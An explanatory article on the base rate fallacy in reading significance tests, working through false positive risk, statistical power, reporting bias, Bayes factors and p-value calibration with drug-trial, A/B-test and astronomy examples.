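# The base rate fallacy in reading experiments: how the share of ideas that work decides what a significant result means

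## What a p-value says and what the base rate fallacy is

The base rate fallacy is the error of judging how likely something is from a striking piece of evidence, such as a positive medical test, while ignoring how common it was to begin with. That initial frequency is the base rate. Psychologists have mostly studied the error with diagnostic tests, but it also distorts how people read experiments. A researcher testing a drug, or a company testing a new version of a web page, usually summarizes the outcome with a number called the p-value and calls the result "statistically significant" if the number is below 0.05. Many readers wrongly take this to mean that the finding has a 95% chance of being real, when the true chance can be far lower.

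### From data to p-value

RealKM's *Statisticians respond to misuse and misinterpretation of “statistical significance” (p-values) in research* gives an example small enough to work by hand, which compares a new treatment with an old one in five pairs. Suppose each pair consists of two similar patients, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the new treatment. A doctor then notes which patient in each pair did better, and in all five it is the one who got the new treatment.

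The null hypothesis is the assumption that a change has no effect. If that is true here, one patient in each pair was going to do better whichever treatment they got, and the coin alone decided whether that counted as a win for the new treatment or the old. Each pair is then a fair coin toss, so the p-value, the chance of five wins out of five, is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, about 0.03. Because the probabilities come from the coin tosses, a randomised experiment can do without assumptions about how patients vary. The statistician Ronald Fisher built a general test on this idea, as Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues explain in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026).

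If the new treatment had won four of the five pairs, the calculation would also have to include a win in all five. There are five ways to win exactly four and one way to win all five, so the p-value is 6/32, about 0.19. In general, a p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis is true. The definition includes more extreme data because every exact outcome of a large experiment is improbable. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times has only a 2.5% chance of landing heads exactly 500 times, yet that result is no evidence that the coin is biased.

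Which results count as "extreme" also depends on direction. The 1/32 counts only wins for the new treatment. A researcher who would have found five wins for the old treatment just as striking should count both outcomes, which doubles the p-value to about 0.06. Researchers call this the two-sided p-value, and most use it by default. In this trial, the choice moves the result from below 0.05 to above it.

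The 0.05 is the significance threshold, written α. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist on distinguishing α from the p-value. The researcher fixes α as part of the design, before seeing any data, and computes the p-value afterwards. The fixed threshold comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a rule that would limit how often its users make errors over many experiments. A Type I error, or false positive, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. A Type II error, or false negative, is a nonsignificant result when the effect exists. The threshold limits the rate of Type I errors. The power of a test is its probability of avoiding a Type II error when an effect of a stated size exists.

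If we count only wins for the new treatment, the five-pair trial is significant only when the new treatment wins all five pairs. A useless treatment does this 3% of the time. A treatment that wins 80% of pairs in the long run does it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the trial misses this large effect two times in three. With 20 pairs, significance requires at least 15 wins, which happens 2% of the time for the useless treatment and 80% of the time for the better one. Power depends on the size of the effect, though. If the treatment wins only 60% of pairs in the long run, the 20-pair trial detects the effect about 13% of the time.

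### Two probabilities that look alike

The p-value and α are probabilities of getting certain results if the treatment has no effect, and power is the probability of getting a significant result if it does have one. Readers want to know instead how likely it is that the treatment works, given the results.

P(E | H) is the probability of some evidence E if a hypothesis H is true, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The base rate fallacy, in the form that matters for experiments, is mistaking P(E | H) for P(H | E). The two can be very different. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play professional basketball.

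The classic illustration is a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, with a test that comes out positive for every ill person and for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. Only one of the 51 people who test positive is therefore ill, which is just under 2%. The 5% error rate is accurate, but it is the share of healthy people who test positive, and a patient with a positive result needs to know the share of people with positive results who are ill. Bird (2021), in *Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy*, supposes that the test also misses 5% of the ill, and gets 1.9%.

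The same test, unchanged, gives very different answers depending on who takes it:

| Ill, out of 1,000 tested | Ill and positive | Healthy and positive | Share of positives who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

So the intuitive answer, 95%, would be correct if half of the people tested were ill. Someone who gives that answer for a rare disease is in effect assuming a base rate of one half, probably without noticing.

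In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School for the chance that a person with a positive test result has the disease, given a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a 5% false positive rate and no knowledge of the person's symptoms. According to Cosmides and Tooby (1996), who later reran the study, 18% of the original group answered 2% and 45% answered 95%.

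Casscells and colleagues never stated how often the test detects the disease in people who have it. This omission doesn't justify the popular answer of 95%, because a test that misses some ill people produces fewer true positives, and the correct figure drops below 2%. A better defense is that doctors seldom test people at random. A respondent who thinks somebody had a reason to order the test will start from a base rate above 1 in 1,000, and Cosmides and Tooby grant that other answers would then be right. But an answer of 95% requires a base rate of about a half, which is hard to reconcile with knowing nothing about the patient.

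Part of the trouble is how the question is worded. Cosmides and Tooby gave the original question to 25 Stanford students, of whom 12% answered correctly and 56% said 95%. Another 25 got a version that counted people ("50 out of every 1,000") and stated that the test catches every case, and 56% of them were right. A third group first had to fill in the intermediate counts, and 76% of them were right. The groups were small, and the new versions differed from the original in several ways. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a 2023 online survey with 681 responses to a similar question, found a much weaker effect, with 9% answering correctly when they saw probabilities and 21% when they saw counts.

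Lawyers call this error the prosecutor's fallacy. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) describes the case of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two babies. An eminent paediatrician had put the chance of two such deaths at 1 in 73 million. The Royal Statistical Society objected that the figure had no statistical basis. Even a sound figure would have given only the probability of the deaths if she was innocent. To find the probability that she was innocent, the jury would have had to weigh that figure against how rarely mothers kill two of their children.

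### The same slip with p-values

In an experiment, an idea that works corresponds to an ill person, a useless idea to a healthy one, and a significant result to a positive test. The threshold α corresponds to the 5% error rate among the healthy, and power to the share of ill people the test catches. Bird gives the extreme example of Dr M, a scientist who has wild ideas, of which 1 in 1,000 is true. Dr M tests every idea properly, with α at 5% and power at 95%. By the same arithmetic as before, about 2% of his significant results come from true ideas.

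Reading p = 0.05 as a 95% chance that an effect is real therefore repeats the mistake in the Harvard answer. Greenland and colleagues point out that if the null hypothesis is true and a researcher rejects it, the chance that the researcher is in error is 100%. The 5% is how often researchers would make that mistake over many tests of true null hypotheses, and nobody can tell from a single significant result whether it came from such a test. Statisticians call the share of significant results that come from useless ideas the false positive risk, and a short formula gives it from the base rate and the power.

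The misreading turns up in the very tools that people use to run experiments. Many of these tools handle A/B tests, which assign users at random to the current version of a product or to a changed one. Kohavi and colleagues collected examples:

- Optimizely, a company that sells A/B testing software, told customers in 2022 that with a 90% significance setting "you can expect a 10% error rate". That holds for changes that do nothing. Among the changes that come out significant, the rate could be almost anything.
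- Adobe's documentation, until December 2021, described the confidence figure as the probability that an improvement was "real".
- *A/B Testing*, a 2013 book by Dan Siroker and Pete Koomen, defines the p-value as the probability that the observed difference "is due to random chance".

Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming that chance alone was at work, so the p-value cannot also be the probability that chance alone was at work. The book's wording sounds harmless, but it makes this mistake, and it is probably the most common version.

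Optimizely now explains significance as "how unusual your experiment results would be if there was no difference", which correctly makes "no difference" the condition. Webflow's *Statistical significance*, a help page for another testing product, still presents the figure as the probability that a difference "is real". No one can estimate that probability without some assumption about the base rate.

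Better training does not seem to stop people from misreading p-values. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians interpret statistical test results. In the best-known questionnaire, from 1986, the psychologist Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a result with p = 0.01 and six false statements about it. For three of the statements, between 60% and 86% of the psychologists agreed. One of the six was that the researcher now knows the probability that the null hypothesis is true. When a later team used the same six statements, 80% of the research methods teachers in its sample accepted at least one.

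These percentages need some caution. Counting people as mistaken for one wrong answer in six is a harsh standard, and Lytsy and colleagues found that some of the studies used unclear questions or even marked a wrong answer as correct. The questionnaires also ask what follows logically from a result, but a psychologist who knows the field may tick the box saying the null hypothesis is improbable for good reasons that have little to do with the p-value. Still, the same mistake has appeared across countries, professions and several decades, so bad questions alone are unlikely to explain it.

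### What a p-value does license

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a statement on p-values, its first on a specific matter of statistical practice. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, says that a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. After five wins out of five, either the new treatment has an effect, or a fairly unlikely run of luck occurred, or something about the trial was not as described. Perhaps the doctor judging the outcomes knew who had received what, or the researchers ran ten such trials and reported the best one. Greenland and colleagues stress this kind of selective reporting, because the calculation assumes that nobody selected the result for its small p-value.

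We can conclude even less from a large p-value. A treatment that wins 80% of pairs will win four out of five on average, but four wins out of five gave a p-value of 0.19, which many people would report as "no effect".

The threshold gives its users a guarantee before they begin. If they run sound experiments and hold to α = 0.05, no more than about 5% of the useless ideas they test will come out significant. Philosophers disagree about whether significance testing itself invites the base rate fallacy or only this reading of it does. The guarantee holds either way, but it covers only the useless ideas, and a reader who sees a significant result doesn't know whether the idea behind it is one of them. Dr M had the same guarantee, and 98% of his discoveries were false. A reader therefore needs to know more before calling a significant result probably real.

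## Calculating the chance that a significant result is false

Dr M's ideas were unusually wild. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through a more ordinary case. Suppose a pharmacologist tests a long series of candidate drugs against a placebo, one at a time. Of these drugs, 10% work and the rest do nothing. The threshold α is 0.05 and the power is 80%. After 1,000 drugs, the pharmacologist can expect this:

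| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Drug is useless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 significant results, 45 come from useless drugs, so the false positive risk is 36%. As with the medical test, the 5% error rate applies only to the 900 useless drugs.

The nonsignificant results look far more trustworthy. A pharmacologist who gives up on a drug after a nonsignificant result is right in 855 of 875 cases, or 98%. Most of that accuracy comes from the base rate, though, since giving up on every drug without testing it would be right 90% of the time.

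Colquhoun checked the arithmetic by simulating 100,000 experiments with no real effect and 100,000 with one. Each compared two groups of 16 observations, and the real effect was as large as the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the individual observations. About 5% of the experiments with no real effect and 78% of those with one gave significant results. At these rates, if 90,000 of 100,000 experiments have no real effect, 12,300 results will be significant and 4,500 of those, or about 37%, will be false.

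This calculation assumes ideal conditions, in which the treatments are properly randomised, the researcher chose a single outcome in advance, and nobody hides a result. The 36% is also an average over all significant results, and a result with a p-value just under 0.05 is more likely than that to be false.

### The formula

The same steps work for any inputs. If someone tests N ideas and a share s of them work, then s·N ideas work and (1−s)·N are useless. The working ideas produce power·s·N significant results, and the useless ones produce α(1−s)·N. Dividing the false ones by the total gives

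**false positive risk = α(1−s) / (α(1−s) + power·s)**

With the drug figures, the risk is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.08) = 0.36, or 36%. It is 100% if s is zero, as Colquhoun assumes for homeopathic pills that are identical to the placebo, and zero if every idea works.

N cancels out, so the 36% doesn't depend on how many tests are run. If a researcher runs only one test, on a drug picked at random from this pool, and the result is significant, the chance that it is false is still 36%.

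The formula takes only one power figure, but ideas differ in how well they work, so the right figure is the average power over all the ideas that work. Suppose half of the 100 working drugs have strong effects, which the test detects 95% of the time, and half have weak effects, which it detects 25% of the time. Together they produce 60 significant results, the same as if each had 60% power. *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine*, a paper on genetic studies, explains this use of average power.

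The formula becomes simpler in odds, which compare the number of cases on one side with the number on the other. If 10% of drugs work, the odds that a drug works are 1 to 9. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives the rule for a sound test:

**odds that a significant result is real = s/(1−s) × power/α**

For the drugs, the odds are 1/9 × 0.8/0.05, or 16 to 9, so 16 of every 25 significant results (64%) are real.

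This version separates the odds before the experiment from the evidence the experiment added. At 80% power and α = 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds that an idea works by 16, however likely it was to work beforehand. If half of the ideas work, the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1. If 1 in 1,000 works, they rise from 1:999 to 16:999, and the finding is still almost certainly false. The factor of 16 is right for a reader who knows only that the result was significant; knowing the exact p-value would give more information.

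A significant result is as likely to be false as true when the odds that an idea works, s/(1−s), equal α/power. This happens when about 6% of ideas work at 80% power, or 20% of ideas at 20% power.

### Why others get 22% from the same inputs

Kohavi and colleagues also assume a base rate of 10%, a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, and calculate a false positive risk of 22%. Their figure differs from Colquhoun's because he and they count different things, and neither calculation contains an arithmetical mistake.

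In a two-sided test, about half of the 45 useless drugs that come out significant look better than the placebo and half look worse. Kohavi and colleagues study changes to websites, where companies drop a change that does significantly worse and count only significant improvements as successes. Counting the drugs the same way leaves 22.5 false successes, and 22.5 / (22.5 + 80) is 22%. The 80 true positives stay, because a drug that works almost never comes out significantly worse than the placebo. In the formula, this means entering 0.025 for α.

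Colquhoun counts significant differences in either direction. That suits a scientist who would publish a surprising result either way, but it seems harsh for his own example, since nobody would announce a new drug because it did worse than a placebo. A researcher who runs a one-sided test at 0.05, however, would still expect 45 useless drugs to look better than a placebo, so the risk is 36% again. The calculation should therefore use the chance that a useless idea produces the kind of result being counted, and two published risks are comparable only if they are based on the same kind of result.

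Some of the ideas that don't work will do harm. Harmful ideas come out significantly better less than 2.5% of the time, so 22% is, if anything, slightly too high.

The figures below use the full 0.05. For a two-sided test in which only improvements count, halve the odds that a result is false.

### When more power helps

| Base rate (s) | 100% power | 80% power | 50% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
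| 50% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 10% | 31% | 36% | 47% | 69% |
| 1% | 83% | 86% | 91% | 96% |

The right-hand columns are plausible. Colquhoun writes that a power of about 0.5 is common in published work and 0.2 is not rare. He cites a 1962 review of 70 studies by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, which found an average power of 0.48 for medium-sized effects and 0.18 for small ones. Half a century later, Button and colleagues estimated that the median power in neuroscience was between 0.08 and 0.31.

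At a base rate of 10%, raising the power from 20% to 80% lowers the risk from 69% to 36%, because the test catches 80 working drugs instead of 20 while the number of false positives stays at 45. Perfect power would add only 20 more true positives and remove no false ones, so the risk would still be 31%. A significant result multiplies the odds that a drug works by 4 at 20% power, 16 at 80% power and 20 at perfect power.

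The base rate matters more than power over the range of this table. Moving from the bottom row to the middle one multiplies the prior odds by 11, while raising power from 20% can multiply it by at most 5. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, a study of 2,766 website experiments, likewise attributes false positives mainly to the large share of changes with no effect, about 70%, rather than to low power.

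The choice of s therefore deserves the most scrutiny, and Colquhoun's critics questioned it. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, call 10% "wholly unrealistic" for experimental science, although they admit to having no more idea of the true figure than he does. If half of the tested ideas work, his calculation gives a 6% risk that a significant result is false, which is little cause for alarm as long as power is high. Colquhoun sees no reason to think that researchers guess right half the time. Settling this requires a measured base rate, which differs widely between fields and companies.

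When a test has very low power, a significant result is hardly evidence that a change works. Kohavi and colleagues discuss an A/B test in which 3 of 82 visitors to the old page took the desired action, against 12 of 75 on the new page. The website that publicised the test reported a 337% improvement with a p-value of 0.009. But a test with about 80 visitors per version has only about 3% power to detect a 10% improvement, and a useless change has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. These chances are nearly equal, so a significant result barely changes the odds that the change works. Even if one change in three works, which is the highest success rate in Kohavi and colleagues' list of companies, the chance that a significant improvement is false is 63%.

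This conclusion depends on assuming an improvement of 10%. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that 80% power to detect an improvement of that size would have taken 41,642 visitors per version. If a 337% improvement were plausible, 80 visitors per version would be plenty, but they had been involved in tens of thousands of such tests and had never seen an improvement anywhere near that large.

### The threshold that gives a 5% risk

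Anyone who wants a 5% risk of a false finding can work out which threshold would give it. Setting the false positive risk to 5% makes the odds of a real result 19 to 1, and rearranging the odds formula gives

**α = (1/19) × power × s/(1−s)**

For the drugs, the threshold is 1/19 × 0.8 × 1/9, or about 0.0047. With a base rate of 50% it is 0.042, so when half of the tested ideas work, the usual 0.05 nearly does what people expect, which is to keep the chance that a significant result is false at 5%. With a base rate of 1% the threshold is about 0.0004. A company that counts only improvements from a two-sided test can double these thresholds, because only half of the test's false positives look like improvements, as in the calculation of the 22%.

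For the A/B test with 3% power, Kohavi and colleagues find that the p-value would have had to be below 0.0016, even at the success rate of one in three. The reported p-value was 0.009, more than five times as high.

A stricter threshold also makes working ideas harder to detect. The number of participants a test needs is proportional to (0.84 + 1.96)², where 0.84 corresponds to 80% power and 1.96 to a two-sided threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.0047 replaces 1.96 with 2.83, so the test needs about 72% more participants to keep 80% power.

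The pharmacologist could instead use the extra participants to increase power, leaving the threshold at 0.05. Power would rise from 80% to about 96%, but the risk that a significant result is false would fall only from 36% to 32%. Using them for the stricter threshold lowers that risk to 5%.

The stricter threshold helps even if there is no money for more participants. At 0.0047 and the original sample size, power drops to about 49%. The 1,000 drugs then produce about 49 true positives and 4 false ones, so about 8% of the significant results are false. The pharmacologist now misses 51 working drugs instead of 20. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful it is to miss a working drug compared with accepting one that doesn't work, which the formula doesn't include.

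### Adding bias

The calculation so far assumes that researchers report whatever the planned analysis showed. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, drops this assumption by adding a term u for bias. It is the proportion of analyses that would not have been findings but that researchers report as findings anyway. They might leave out certain patients, look through subgroups until one shows a difference, change the definition of the disease, or report only the outcomes that worked. Ioannidis assumes that u is the same for working and useless ideas, because researchers don't know which ideas work.

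In the example of 1,000 drugs, 855 useless drugs had nonsignificant results. If u = 10%, a tenth of these, 85.5, become findings, and so do 2 of the 20 working drugs that the tests missed. There are then 82 true findings and 130.5 false ones, and the risk that a finding is false rises from 36% to 61%. Nearly all the findings that bias adds are false because useless drugs make up nearly all of the nonsignificant results.

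To account for bias, the formula uses α + u(1−α) in place of α, and power + u(1−power) in place of power. In the drug example, the chance that a useless drug is reported as a finding rises from 5% to 14.5%, while the chance for a working drug rises only from 80% to 82%. A reported finding then multiplies the odds that a drug works by less than 6, instead of 16.

Larger samples can't fix this. In a reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) points out that bias limits how credible findings can be even when both kinds of statistical error approach zero. Suppose the tests detected all 100 working drugs and passed none of the useless ones by chance. With u at 10%, researchers would still report 90 of the 900 useless drugs as effective, and 47% of all findings would be false.

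In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but object that Ioannidis's bias term determines too much of the result in advance. Even 10% bias, which he treats as minimal, drastically weakens the evidence any study can provide. As a result, they argue, the only studies he rates as more likely right than wrong are those he gave at least an even chance of being right from the start.

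For a randomised trial with 80% power and an even chance that the treatment works, Autzen (*Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, 2022) calculates that 94% of significant results are real if there is no bias. Ioannidis's figure is about 85%, which his formula gives when the bias term u is 10%. The gap is much wider for exploratory studies of disease risks, where Ioannidis assumes one real relationship for every ten that are not real. At 80% power and without bias, Autzen finds that 62% of significant results are real. Ioannidis's figure is about 20%, which his formula gives only if u is around 30%. For well-powered studies of this kind, the claim that most findings are false comes from the bias term.

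Ioannidis replied that even without bias, most findings would probably be false outside large studies and randomised trials. That holds if power is low. With 20% power and no bias, the same exploratory studies would be right only 29% of the time. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much bias there is and how small the studies are, and his illustrative values for u don't establish either.

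Goodman and Greenland also dispute Ioannidis's claim that findings in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same questions, are less likely to be true. Suppose ten teams each test all 1,000 drugs, honestly and independently. A useless drug has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so about 361 useless drugs get one, as do practically all of the 100 working drugs. Of the drugs with at least one significant result, 78% are useless, which is the quantity Ioannidis calculates. But the ten teams together produce 800 true and 450 false significant results, so any single significant result still has a 36% chance of being false, as Goodman and Greenland would expect.

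Each figure is right for a different reader. The 78% applies to someone who hears only that at least one of the ten studies was positive. Someone who sees all ten results can usually tell whether a drug works, because a working drug will have about eight positive results and a useless one will have none or one.

### The names for this quantity

Researchers used this calculation before it had a settled name. The geneticist Newton Morton applied it to studies that trace genes through families. In 2001 Jonathan Sterne and George Davey Smith worked it out for medical journals. They assumed that 10% of hypotheses are true and that average power is 50%, which gives a false positive risk of 47%. *Some gentle statistics*, a summary for readers of the medical journal *BMJ*, called the 10% "a reasonable assumption".

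In 2004 the epidemiologist Sholom Wacholder and colleagues introduced the term "false positive report probability" for the chance that a significant result is false. They wanted a tool for studies linking genes to diseases, a field with a poor record. Researchers could by then test thousands of genes, of which very few matter for any one disease. Ioannidis later illustrated the problem with 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. At 60% power and α = 0.05, the tests would find six of the ten, along with about 5,000 variants that have no effect, so only 12 in every 10,000 significant results would be real. If bias also turned 10% of the otherwise nonsignificant results into reported findings (u = 10%), only 4.4 in every 10,000 findings would be real.

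Wacholder's remedy was to fix the acceptable risk that a significant result is false and let the threshold vary with how plausible each association was before the study. Wacholder (2004) himself confuses the term in *When is a finding in molecular epidemiology ready for prime time?*, a set of lecture slides. For an association with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real before the study, the slides mistakenly give the false positive report probability as about 2%. That figure is the chance that the association is real after a significant result, and the false positive report probability is about 98%. A later slide lists the risk of misinterpretation among the method's disadvantages.

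Ioannidis calculated the share of significant findings that are true. He called it the positive predictive value, a term also used for the share of positive medical test results that are correct. As Ioannidis noted, it equals 1 minus Wacholder's probability, so for the 1,000 drugs it is 64%.

In 2014 Colquhoun went back to counting false results and called their share of the significant results the false discovery rate. Statisticians already used that term for the share of false findings in a whole batch, and their methods for controlling it don't help with a single test. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra*, conceded that the name might have been a mistake and suggested "false-positive rate" instead. But many people use that term for the share of useless ideas that come out significant, which is α. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the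 misinterpretation of p-values*, settled on "false positive risk", and Kohavi and colleagues adopted it for A/B tests.

The false positive rate and the false positive risk are both abbreviated FPR. An FPR of 5% in an article or dashboard could therefore mean that 5% of useless ideas produce significant results or that 5% of significant results are false.

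## What one particular p-value shows

The 36% risk in the drug example is an average over all 125 significant results. A pharmacologist who has just finished one test also has its exact p-value, perhaps 0.049 or perhaps 0.0004. Both are below 0.05, but the result with p = 0.049 is far more likely to be a false positive.

### "Below 0.05" and "equal to 0.049"

If a drug is useless, all p-values are equally likely. A sound test gives a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of such cases and below 0.04 in 4%, so 1% fall between the two, and the same goes for any other interval of that width. Working drugs tend to produce much smaller p-values. At 80% power, about 31% of them produce one below 0.001. The 125 significant results therefore divide like this:

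| p-value | Working drugs | Useless drugs | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 31 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 28 | 8 | 23% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 21 | 36 | 63% |
| All below 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |

The pharmacologist can expect nine useless drugs and fewer than three working ones to produce p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, so about 77% of these barely significant results are false positives.

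Colquhoun got almost the same answer by simulation. He took his 100,000 experiments with a real effect and 100,000 without, and kept only those with a p-value between 0.045 and 0.05, which left 1,424 with a real effect and 511 without. If half of all tested ideas work, 26% of these results are false, compared with 6% of all significant results. If 10% work, 76% are false.

Colquhoun argues that someone interpreting a single experiment with p = 0.047 should compare it only with other experiments that came out near 0.047, because much of the "below 0.05" group consists of stronger results, which this experiment did not produce. That seems right for a single result with a known p-value. The 36% is still useful for other questions, such as how many of the drugs that pass this year's tests will turn out not to work.

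Colquhoun also calculates how confident a reader must have been beforehand for the risk of a false positive to be only 5%. He applies this to a study in *Science* which concluded that electromagnetic stimulation of the brain improved memory, with p = 0.043. Even if the study had good power, the reader would need to have been 85% sure the effect was real before seeing any data.

### The Bayes factor

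The Bayes factor measures how much a result should change the odds. It is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and it enters Bayes' theorem like this:

**odds of an effect after the data = odds of an effect before the data × Bayes factor**

Statisticians call these the posterior odds and the prior odds. The prior odds are the s/(1−s) of the odds formula.

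In the five-pair trial, the probability of five wins out of five is 1/32 if the treatment is useless and 0.33 if it wins 80% of pairs in the long run. The Bayes factor favoring the 80% treatment over the useless one is therefore about 10. For a treatment that wins only 60% of pairs, it is 2.5. The p-value is 1/32 in both cases, because it is calculated only from the assumption that the treatment is useless.

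*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) gives the example of five heads in five tosses. This result is 32 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, but only about 1.2 times as probable if the person tossing has a slight tendency to produce heads. If the fifth toss had been tails, the p-value would have been 0.19, which doesn't show that a two-headed coin had been ruled out.

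The factor of 16 from the odds formula, power divided by α, is also the Bayes factor when we know only that the result was significant. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) uses this factor only before the experiment, then replaces it with the Bayes factor for the observed data.

### Goodman and Greenland's objection

Ioannidis's calculation of how many published findings are false treats p = 0.0001 and p = 0.04 as the same event. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, show how much this matters. For a one-sided test with 80% power, they compare exact p-values with statements that the p-value was below some threshold:

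| Reported result | Bayes factor | Chance the effect is real, if it was 1% before |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | 2.7 | 3% |
| p ≤ 0.05 | 16 | 14% |
| p = 0.01 | 15 | 13% |
| p = 0.001 | 99 | 50% |
| p ≤ 0.001 | 274 | 73% |

Strong data can make an unlikely idea believable if we use the exact p-value. If we treat every result below 0.05 the same, a significant result multiplies the odds that the idea works by 16, however extreme the data are.

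Ioannidis replied that he had not assumed that all significant p-values are around 0.05, and that his equations work with any threshold. This answers only part of the objection. A threshold of 0.001 gives a factor of 274, which is the average for all results below 0.001, but the factor for a p-value of exactly 0.001 is 99. His bias term also removes most of the benefit of a stricter threshold. Goodman and Greenland calculate that with 30% bias and 95% power, the factor is at most 3.2 even as the threshold approaches zero.

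Ioannidis's better point was that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. In the drug example, such results raise the odds that a drug works only about fivefold (21% of working drugs land there, against 4% of useless ones), so a factor of 16 is too high for them. Goodman and Greenland accept that p-values in this range can't make an idea more likely true than false if its starting probability was below roughly 5–10%. So Ioannidis's shortcut overstates the evidence from the weaker half of these findings and understates the evidence from the stronger half. How much his conclusion would change depends on the p-values in each field, and both sides asked for more data on those.

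### The most that a p-value can show

All these Bayes factors assume a particular size of effect, which experimenters rarely know. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, avoid this assumption by finding the alternative hypothesis under which the observed p-value most strongly favours an effect. This gives an upper limit on the strength of the evidence, whatever the true size of the effect.

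If there is no effect, the p-values from many experiments form a flat curve of height 1 between 0 and 1. If there is an effect, small p-values are more common, so the curve is high near zero and falls to the right. Sellke and colleagues start with curves of the form ξ·p^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1. At ξ = 1 the curve is flat, and as ξ shrinks, the p-values concentrate closer to zero. The height of the curve at the observed p-value is the Bayes factor in favour of an effect.

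At p = 0.05 this height can't be very large. If ξ is close to 1 the curve barely rises above the flat line, and if ξ is tiny nearly all the p-values lie far below 0.05, which leaves few at 0.05 itself. Calculus gives the best compromise, ξ = −1/ln(p), and the resulting bound:

**Bayes factor for the null hypothesis ≥ −e·p·ln(p)**

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.05, the bound is 2.718 × 0.05 × 3.00, or 0.41. Dividing 1 by the unrounded value gives the largest possible Bayes factor for an effect, which is 2.46. The last two columns below multiply this into the prior odds:

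| p-value | Odds of an effect rise at most | Null keeps at least, if s = 50% | Null keeps at least, if s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 times | 29% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 8 times | 11% | 53% |
| 0.005 | 14 times | 7% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 53 times | 2% | 14% |

With a base rate of 10%, a drug with p = 0.05 has at least a 79% chance of being useless, compared with an average of 36% across all significant results. Even at p = 0.005, which some statisticians want as the new threshold for significance, the chance is at least 39%.

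The bound requires a p-value that is uniformly distributed when there is no effect, and it applies only when p is below 1/e, about 0.37. The null hypothesis must be precise, meaning that the effect is zero or negligible, as opposed to "zero or harmful". When the effect is real, the share of results below a given cut-off that also lie below half of it must not fall as the cut-off moves towards zero. Many common tests meet this last condition, so the bound applies to far more than the curves used to derive it.

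Sellke and colleagues simulated drug trials in which half the drugs were useless. They report that typically close to 50% of the results with p near 0.05 came from useless drugs, which is well above this minimum.

Astronomers have used the formula in reverse to convert Bayes factors into "sigmas", the number of standard errors between a result and what the null hypothesis predicts. *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances* (Kipping and Benneke, 2025) discusses a claim that the atmosphere of the planet K2-18 b contains one or both of two sulfur gases. The lowest reported Bayes factor was 17.5, which the formula converts to 2.9 sigma. A press release described the three-sigma result as having a 0.3% probability of occurring by chance, a common misreading of a p-value. If the gases had a 50% chance of being there before the data were seen, a Bayes factor of 17.5 leaves about a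 5% chance that they aren't.

Kipping and Benneke blame the conversion from the Bayes factor to sigmas, which they say gives the largest number of sigmas the data could support. Where the bound holds, it gives the smallest, because a Bayes factor of 17.5 requires a p-value of about 0.004 or less, which means at least 2.9 sigma. Their advice to report the Bayes factor itself is still sensible, because it would have prevented the press release's mistake.

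### When a significant result favours the null

Higher power makes a result with p < 0.05 more trustworthy, but it helps much less when p is exactly 0.05. For p = 0.05, Colquhoun calculates Bayes factors of 3.1, 3.9 and 2.8 in favor of a real effect at 22%, 46% and 78% power. If power rises much further, the Bayes factor drops below 1, which means the significant result is evidence against the effect.

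Suppose a test has 98% power. A working drug will nearly always produce a p-value far below 0.05, and will produce one between 0.04 and 0.05 only about 0.5% of the time. A useless drug produces a p-value in that range 1% of the time, so a p-value of 0.045 is about twice as probable if the drug is useless. Among the cases that Sellke and colleagues plot, the one most favourable to an effect has roughly 52% power, and there a working drug produces a p-value in that range 3.7% of the time.

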